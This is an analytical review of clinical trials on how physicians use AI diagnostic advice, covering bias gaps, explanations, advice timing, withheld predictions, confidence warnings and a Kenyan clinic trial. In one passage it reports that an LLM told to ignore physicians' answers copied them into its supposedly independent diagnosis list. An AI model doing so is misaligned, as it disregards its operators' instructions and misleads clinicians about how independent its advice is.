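Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient describing possible heart trouble. The script was the same, but 25 physicians saw a white man and 25 a Black woman, and nobody told them that the patient varied. They answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. For the first two, they then read an answer the researchers had obtained from GPT-4 in advance. For the other two, they could question the model themselves. They could then change their answer to each question.

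Correct answers rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman. The gap between them was 16 points before the advice and 15 points after it, so the advice barely changed it. The direction of the gap was unexpected, because an earlier study with the same videos had found physicians less accurate for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over a video call, or that this kind of bias does not appear consistently.

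With the advice, physicians' accuracy improved equally for both patients, but they had started with more wrong answers for the white man. They therefore corrected a smaller share of their errors for him (about a third) than for the Black woman (nearly half). If they had corrected the same share for both, the gap would have shrunk to about 10 points. With so few answers, the difference between these shares could easily be due to chance.

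The researchers conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. Their test for a difference between the two gains gave P = .88, but a trial this small could produce a high P value even if there were a difference. Physicians could gain only whole answers, so an average gain of 0.7 answers means that some gained at least one and others gained none. This variation alone gives the estimated change in the gap a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore cannot rule out a widening of 5 points, which a larger experiment on skin disease found. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 500 physicians, even if their gains varied as little as possible.

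Even with more physicians, the trial could not separate the effect of race from that of sex, or either from the way a particular actor delivered the lines, because it used one case and one actor per group. In *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients*, Reissman quotes Damon Centola, one of the researchers, who says that if the physicians' first answers had been more biased, "we don't know how that would have affected" the AI's responses. This uncertainty matters most for the two questions on which physicians typed their own prompts, because an LLM can pick up a physician's assumptions and return them as advice.

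### Even advice, uneven use

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran the larger experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others, from 39 countries. Each physician saw a photograph with no medical history, typed up to three diagnoses and then saw an AI suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first. The researchers counted the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types as dark and the rest as light.

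Physicians received suggestions from one of two AI systems. The less accurate system was right for 47 percent of all images. On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, it was right for 58 percent of dark-skin images and 56 percent of light-skin images, so auditing the model alone would have shown no disadvantage for dark skin.

On those eight diseases, this system raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27 to 36 percent among dermatologists and from 13 to 22 percent among primary care physicians. Without advice, dermatologists were 5 points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and primary care physicians were 3 points less accurate. With advice, the gap widened by another 5 points among primary care physicians (P = .008), but Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. Since primary care physicians gained 9 points on average, a widening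 of 5 implies that they gained roughly twice as much on light skin as on dark.

A model that is equally accurate across groups can have this effect if physicians accept its corrections more readily for one group. In an invented example, physicians working alone correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The model is right for 80 percent of the patients they misdiagnose in each group, so it offers 24 corrections in group A and 32 in group B. For simplicity, the example assumes that the model's wrong advice does no harm.

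| Corrections physicians accept | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no advice) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 50% in both groups | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| 50% in A, 37.5% in B | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| 50% in A, 25% in B | 82 | 68 | 14 |

The same calculation can be written as a formula:

change in gap = p × [u_A × (1 − a_A) − u_B × (1 − a_B)]

Here p is the share of physicians' errors for which the system has the right answer, a is physicians' accuracy without the system in each group, and u is the share of corrections they accept. If physicians accept corrections equally often in both groups, the gap narrows, because the group that starts out worse has more errors to correct. The gap widens only if physicians accept corrections for that group so much less often that this outweighs its higher error rate.

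Most of the 5-point widening of the gap must come from correct suggestions that helped less on dark skin, because the losses from wrong suggestions were too small to produce it. When the suggestion was wrong, primary care physicians' accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. A physician who has seen only the red version might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease. Two-thirds of the primary care physicians said they had not received enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients, compared with one-third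 of the dermatologists. This supports the explanation, but testing it directly would require comparing how often physicians accept correct suggestions on each skin tone.

A gap can also widen when physicians treat the advice the same way for every patient. This happens if, for one group, the model is mostly right about patients whom physicians already diagnose correctly, so it can fix few errors. This is unlikely to explain much of the widening here, because primary care physicians got so few diagnoses right on their own.

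### A model trained for equal accuracy

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports narrower gaps between patient groups after AI advice. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers trained their models to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. During training, a second network predicts skin tone from the first network's internal representation of the image, and the first network is penalized when the prediction is correct. For a model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, this reduced the difference in accuracy between skin tones from 9.1 points to 2.1 without lowering overall accuracy.

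The researchers tested that model with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice, and the advice was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Advice raised their accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, and the gap between skin tones fell from 3.2 to 1.7 points. The change in the gap was not statistically significant (P = .356), so the result does not establish that the gap shrank. The gap was significant before the advice but not after it, but a small change can move a result across the threshold for significance.

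In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 11.5 percent of cases without advice and about 33 percent with it. The accuracy gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller gap runs from −1.8 to 7.6 points, so the true gap may have disappeared or grown. The advice removed about 24 percent of physicians' errors overall. Removing that share on each skin tone would have narrowed the gap by 1.1 points, so equal use of the advice would account for much of the 1.7-point fall.

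The advice these physicians saw was also better than the model usually gives. The researchers chose images for which its suggestions were right about 79 percent of the time and balanced them by skin tone. In ordinary testing, the model's average accuracy on the four main diseases was 48 percent, and it was 5.6 points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The experiment with lay people was more realistic in this respect, because the advice was right for 83 percent of the photographs, close to the model's 85 percent accuracy in testing.

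Xu and colleagues also compared four ways of presenting the advice: a bare prediction with a confidence level, a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, and a written explanation from an LLM. Among lay people, the written explanation had the largest effects, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The bare prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes lay people's overall gain to their reliance on a model that happened to be very good.

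Such reliance makes a model more harmful when its accuracy differs between patient groups. Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of patients with light skin but only 60 percent of those with dark skin, and lay people respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment. The prediction alone would widen the gap between the two groups by about 7 percentage points, and the written explanation would widen it by about 10.

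Among physicians, the prediction alone helped most, raising accuracy by 25.8 points, and the written explanation helped least, raising it by 17.7 points, although the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students deferred more to the AI on the same task. But the physicians were right in only about one case in nine on their own, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

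Some participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own diagnosis. Their final accuracy was about the same, but more of them counted as "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations. This measure exaggerates deference on a hard task, because it also counts physicians who would have missed the diagnosis anyway. In the published abstract, as listed by Stanford University, the researchers write only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

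### When the advice itself is biased

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested deliberately biased advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, which they were told to do only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

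The researchers biased one model by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short sentences, which made it more likely to suggest police help for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants read a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence, but only if the model had detected one.

| Clinicians' advice | Odds ratio, African-American vs. white | Odds ratio, Muslim vs. religion not mentioned |
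|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

An odds ratio of 1 means that clinicians were equally likely to call the police for both groups, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. If clinicians called the police for 40 percent of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would correspond to about 51 percent for African-American men in the same situation. The biased recommendations created a gap that was absent when clinicians decided without advice. Non-experts responded similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72.

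The strongest evidence for flags comes from how often clinicians followed the model. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags reduced the racial gap is weaker. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance, while the difference for Muslim men is less likely to be. Clinicians responded to flags from an unbiased model. Adam and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the biased model's flags because it flagged too many calls.

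The researchers describe decisions without advice as unbiased, but the evidence for this is also limited. The interval for race reaches 1.17, so a modest bias against African-American men remains possible. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, voice or photograph might have revealed biases that their experiment missed.

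In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from vignettes. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, but 61.7 percent of the time with predictions from a model that was systematically biased on features such as the patient's age. When the researchers added images that highlighted what the model had relied on, accuracy was 63.9 percent. The images sometimes highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

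These figures measure overall accuracy, not differences between groups, but they indicate how large a gap such a model could create. Sound predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, to about 77 percent. If a hospital's model gave sound advice for younger patients and biased advice for older ones, and clinicians were equally accurate for both groups without it, their accuracy would end up about 13 points lower for the older group.

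AI advice can bias decisions that would have been fair without it. The bias might come from the labels developers trained the model on, as with the software that predicted cost instead of illness.

### Conditions behind the narrower gaps

The experiments that measured a gap in accuracy before and after advice can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the advice shown | Gap before | Gap after |
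|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, physicians | Same prepared advice for both patients on two of four questions | 16 points | 15 points |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 83% | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians | 79% | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Groh and colleagues, primary care physicians | 47% | 3 points | About 8 points |
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists | 47% | 5 points | No significant widening |

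The gap in the first row favored the Black woman, and those in the other rows favored patients with light skin.

Xu and colleagues argue that the gap narrowed in their experiments but widened among primary care physicians in Groh and colleagues' earlier experiment because the accuracy of the advice differed. Groh and colleagues also tested another system, which was right for 84 percent of images, and Xu and colleagues report that primary care physicians had a smaller gap when they used it than when they had no advice. This is better evidence than a comparison between the two studies because Groh and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to the two systems within one experiment.

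A more accurate system offers more corrections, and it may also make physicians more willing to accept them. Groh and colleagues told participants the right diagnosis after each image, so participants could learn how reliable their system was. On images where the two systems made identical predictions, primary care physicians changed their diagnoses 61 percent of the time with the more accurate system and 54 percent of the time with the less accurate one. As physicians come closer to accepting every correction, their acceptance rates can differ less between skin tones.

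In all three cases where the gap narrowed, participants judged photographs of skin without a medical history or examination, and the advice was right about 80 percent of the time on both light and dark skin. For physicians, the researchers had to produce this accuracy themselves. Xu and colleagues selected the images, while Groh and colleagues made their better system by changing 65 percent of the original system's wrong answers to right ones. Only the lay participants saw advice about as accurate as the model's was in ordinary testing. The results for physicians therefore indicate what a better system might do, but are weaker evidence about the systems the researchers had built.

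The effect of advice on the gap can depend on who uses the system as well as on its accuracy. The system that widened the gap among primary care physicians did not significantly widen it among dermatologists. When Groh and colleagues counted a case as correct if any diagnosis on the final list was right, the effect of advice on the gap was 8 points more favorable to dark skin among dermatologists than among primary care physicians (P = .034). A hospital that tested a system only with its dermatologists could therefore miss a gap that appears when its primary care physicians use it.

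## Explanations, timing and warnings

Software can give reasons for a diagnosis, show its advice before or after the physician has formed her own opinion, and hide predictions that are probably wrong or mark them as doubtful. Researchers have tested whether each of these designs helps physicians reject more wrong advice without losing the benefit of correct advice.

### Reasons that persuade and reasons physicians can check

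An explanation gives a physician something to check. If the AI cites a finding she can't see on the scan, she has reason to doubt its diagnosis. But an LLM generates its explanation to fit the answer it has already reached, so its reasoning may be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of AI explanations on 257 clinical-year students at a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 cases, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half of the students also read GPT-4o's reasons. GPT-4o's recommendations were right about 73 percent of the time, while the students scored 61.7 percent on similar questions without its help.

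When the AI's recommendation was right, students who read the reasons gave the correct drug an average of 93.7 points, compared with 87.4 for students who did not. When it was wrong, they gave the correct drug 9.4 points, compared with 14.3. Since reasons added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong, they improve the average result if the AI is right more than 44 percent of the time. In this study, they improved it by 3.3 points.

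The effect depended on whether the student's own first choice was right. The last two columns give the average points for the correct drug after the recommendation.

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The AI's reasons helped students who had started with the wrong drug and harmed those who had started with the right one. For the second group, the AI would have to be right in 96 percent of cases before its reasons helped on balance. A student can't apply this finding to herself, because she doesn't know whether her first choice is right. But the finding suggests that reasons help people less if they are usually right on their own.

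Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Students who read reasons treated it as 88.2 percent accurate when it was right and 79.2 percent when it was wrong. Without reasons, the figures were 83.9 and 75.8 percent. Suppose a student gives a drug 30 points and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other drugs, she should raise the drug to 82 points. If she treats the AI as 88.2 percent accurate, she will raise the drug to 93.

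The researchers conclude that giving reasons for advice made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is mixed. Students changed their minds more when given reasons, and this increase was larger after wrong advice than after right advice, which supports the conclusion. But the difference in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice was about the same with reasons (9 points) as without them (8 points).

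Half of the students saw percentages, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, these students lost 6.6 points if they were shown reasons, compared with 3.1 for those who saw one drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the harm worse, but their standard errors suggest that the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also resisted wrong advice better overall. When shown reasons, they gave the correct drug 11.6 points, compared with 7.3 for students who saw a single recommendation. However, they benefited slightly less from right advice. A trial listed by UCSF will test whether showing a 95 percent confidence interval improves clinicians' diagnoses of chest pain and breathlessness.

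### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's answers as a short statement, a list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

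| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

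Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an LLM's reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. Their figures only partly support this, because radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the short statement. They did better overall with the reasoning than with the short statement, partly because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, and partly because they accepted more of its correct diagnoses.

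The step-by-step group still did better than the short-statement group after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (P = .016). But the advantage was not significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6 percent with the short statement.

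### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, average accuracy was higher with fuller reasoning. When the advice was wrong, however, reasons hurt the students' performance but made no clear difference to the radiologists'. The comparisons also differed, because the students saw either no reasons or some, while even the short statements shown to the radiologists averaged 63 words and sometimes included a little reasoning.

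The type of explanation matters. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list as with the step-by-step argument, although the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so physicians stop searching for others. Outside medicine, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people followed wrong predictions too often when they saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Examples of similar cases reduced this over-reliance. But type alone can't explain the conflict, because GPT-4o also gave the students a reasoned argument.

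The task may explain more of the difference. A radiologist could look at the scan for the mass behind the eye that GPT-4 mentioned, but a student could check GPT-4o's statement that very high-risk patients should get a statin first only by knowing the treatment rules, which the question was meant to test.

Expertise probably contributes as well. In the skin disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, medical students deferred to the AI more than primary care physicians did on the same task. Yet among Khanna's students, adding reasons to wrong AI advice lowered the scores of more able students who were unsure of their answers by 12.4 points, a larger drop than for the students as a whole. These students had more right answers to lose and may not have known enough to defend them. An experiment that gave students and specialists the same cases and reasons could separate the effect of expertise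 from that of the task.

### Who gives an opinion first

A physician who sees the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it, but if she tells an LLM her own diagnosis first, the LLM may copy hers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work on up to six vignettes using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

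In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. In both groups, the system could produce a table of the physician's and the AI's diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each one.

Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when the AI came second and 85 percent when it came first. The 3-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect only differences of 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

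The trial is a weak test of the danger of showing physicians the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87 percent and the researchers planted no errors, so copying its answer would usually have raised a physician's score. With a less accurate system, the same anchoring could lower scores. Xu and colleagues found more signs of deference when participants saw the AI's answer first.

Putting the AI second did not prevent harm either. After reading its analysis, physicians scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. The AI had also seen the physicians' answers and copied from them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI came second, compared with 3 percent when it came first.

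A hospital could avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the physician record her diagnosis before she sees the software's, and having the software analyze the case without hers. The screen would then show both. This would probably take more time. Cases took an average of 57 seconds longer in the AI-second group, although the difference could be due to chance.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which physicians gained little from an ordinary LLM on the same vignettes. Experience with generative AI may also have contributed, since 32 percent of physicians in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8 percent in the later one. Some of the 6.8-point gain in the AI-second group may come from physicians looking at each case twice.

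### When the software withholds a prediction

Developers can program a system to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Simulations of the method usually assume that a clinician who sees no prediction decides as she would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by giving 259 clinicians vignettes based on real patients with acute respiratory failure.

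Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them or none. Clinicians decided whether to treat each condition. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction for those six. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions that the researchers had identified as harmful, about 90 percent of which were wrong. These clinicians still saw the predictions for the other conditions.

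The table covers only the conditions with harmful predictions.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions that needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians still left 11 more of every 100 conditions untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

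The data give only limited support to the explanation that clinicians took the message as reassurance that the condition was absent. Reassured clinicians would treat less often whether or not the patient had the condition, so unnecessary treatment should have fallen below its level without AI. It stayed about the same, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall. The clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder than the ones they had judged without AI, which would be unexpected if they had felt reassured. Before starting, they had to confirm that the message did not mean the condition was absent.

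The researchers also suggest that the visible predictions drew attention away from the hidden one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may treat that and think too little about pneumonia. This explanation fits the missed treatments, but like the previous explanation, it predicts fewer unnecessary treatments.

The order of the cases may have contributed to the missed treatments. Every clinician started with the cases without AI, and no group continued without it. Missed treatments then rose by about the same amount in both groups, so some of the rise could reflect fatigue or haste later in the survey. A group that judged all nine patients without AI would show how much of the rise this explains.

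Familiarity with decision support may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it in practice but by only 2 points among those who had. The clinicians who had used it were older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

The experiment also made the method look more accurate than it would be in practice. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital's software would have to estimate which ones to withhold, so it would show some wrong predictions and probably withhold more correct ones than the researchers did.

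### Traffic lights and shared errors

Software can also show doubtful advice with a warning. The June 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such warnings with 72 physicians. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations in the trial contained planted errors. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a confidence rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings had no effect on scores for the three sound recommendations, they raised scores for the three flawed ones by about 15 points.

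According to the trial's registration, three LLMs rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating determined the color. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange meant an average above it but below 100 percent, and green meant an average of 100 percent. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was rating its own advice.

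Averaging can hide one model's low confidence. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85 percent and two of the models are completely confident in a wrong recommendation. The third model's confidence would have to be below 55 percent for the light to turn red. If all three were completely confident in the wrong recommendation, the physician would see a green light next to it.

The trial may understate this risk because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 may easily detect a mistake inserted into its answer, but it is less likely to detect one that comes from a gap in its own knowledge. Models trained on similar text may have the same gap. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another, and that LLMs may favor their own output.

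Suppose an LLM gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each of three raters misses 20 percent of the errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only about 1 of the 100. If instead the raters share a gap in knowledge that makes them all miss the same 30 errors, and each independently misses 20 percent of the other 70, all three will miss about 31. If those 31 get a green light, along with 800 of the 900 correct recommendations, only about 4 percent of green lights will be wrong, compared with 10 percent of all recommendations. Physicians would have good reason to trust green lights, but they would probably catch few of the 31 errors. A trial could measure this risk directly by using the LLM's own mistakes and counting how many got each color.

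### Accuracy on similar cases

The traffic-light trial tested its two warnings together, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure or the colored light helped. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Gurney, Behzad and colleagues studied 272 participants and five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how well the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. This suggests that the light helped more than the accuracy figure in the traffic-light trial, since only the light changed from case to case.

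A physician can't tell from a system's overall accuracy when to reject its advice. Suppose a system is right in 94 percent of 900 ordinary cases but only 54 percent of 100 unusual ones, and a physician working alone is right in 80 percent of each. The system's overall accuracy is 90 percent, so if she always follows it, she will be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. If she knows its accuracy on each kind of case, she can follow it on the ordinary ones and use her own judgment on the unusual ones, and she will be right in 926.

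Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better. If a hospital judged such a display by asking physicians whether it helped them understand the AI, it could therefore reject one that improves their decisions.

The display also needs enough similar cases with known diagnoses. With 20 cases, an observed accuracy of 54 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points, and even with 100 the margin is about 10. Patients with rare diseases, or from groups that seldom appear in a hospital's records, would get the least reliable figures.

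## Results from working clinics

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases, stored images or actors, so no patient's health depended on the result. Tests on real patients are less common. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a September 2026 review, found that 8 of 20 studies tested a tool in live or prospective use, mostly at a single hospital.

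### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients' health after visits to 16 clinics in the Penda Health network in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult, a tool built into the clinics' electronic records, and 51 to use the same records without it.

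*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or medication and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that draw on Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. A green check mark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

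Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Two physicians checked each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial did not establish a benefit, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

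The evidence on serious harm is weaker. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial does not rule out that the tool nearly doubled the risk.

### How adjustment reversed the result

The two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, this imbalance distorts the raw comparison. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

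| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic 2 | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool lowers the odds of failure by about a quarter in each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool because half of the patients in its group went to clinic 1, where failures are common, compared with a quarter of the other patients. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

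Uneven attendance likely caused the reversal in Kenya, but this is unproven because the paper gives no failure rates by clinic. A few officers with many patients and unusually frequent failures could have had a similar effect. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

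### Better notes and unheeded alerts

Physicians who did not know whether an officer had used the tool also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

These ratings depend on the officers' notes, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into them. A fuller note can make the same care look better. When the researchers examined care for particular conditions, they found little sign of improvement. Officers used antibiotics correctly for 42 percent of feverish patients with the tool and 46 percent without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Spending on antibiotics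 did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the reviewers considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. The counts in Agweyu and colleagues' flow chart rule out acceptance of bad advice as the explanation for this last figure.

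| Officer's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 232 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. The reviewers were mostly criticizing under-reliance, which also limited what radiologists and dermatologists gained from AI in the experiments described earlier.

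Some officers may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Others may have seen the alert too late. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up their decisions after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

### The earlier study of the same tool

Korom and colleagues studied a nearly identical version of AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Their abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the tool's group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could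 easily be due to chance.

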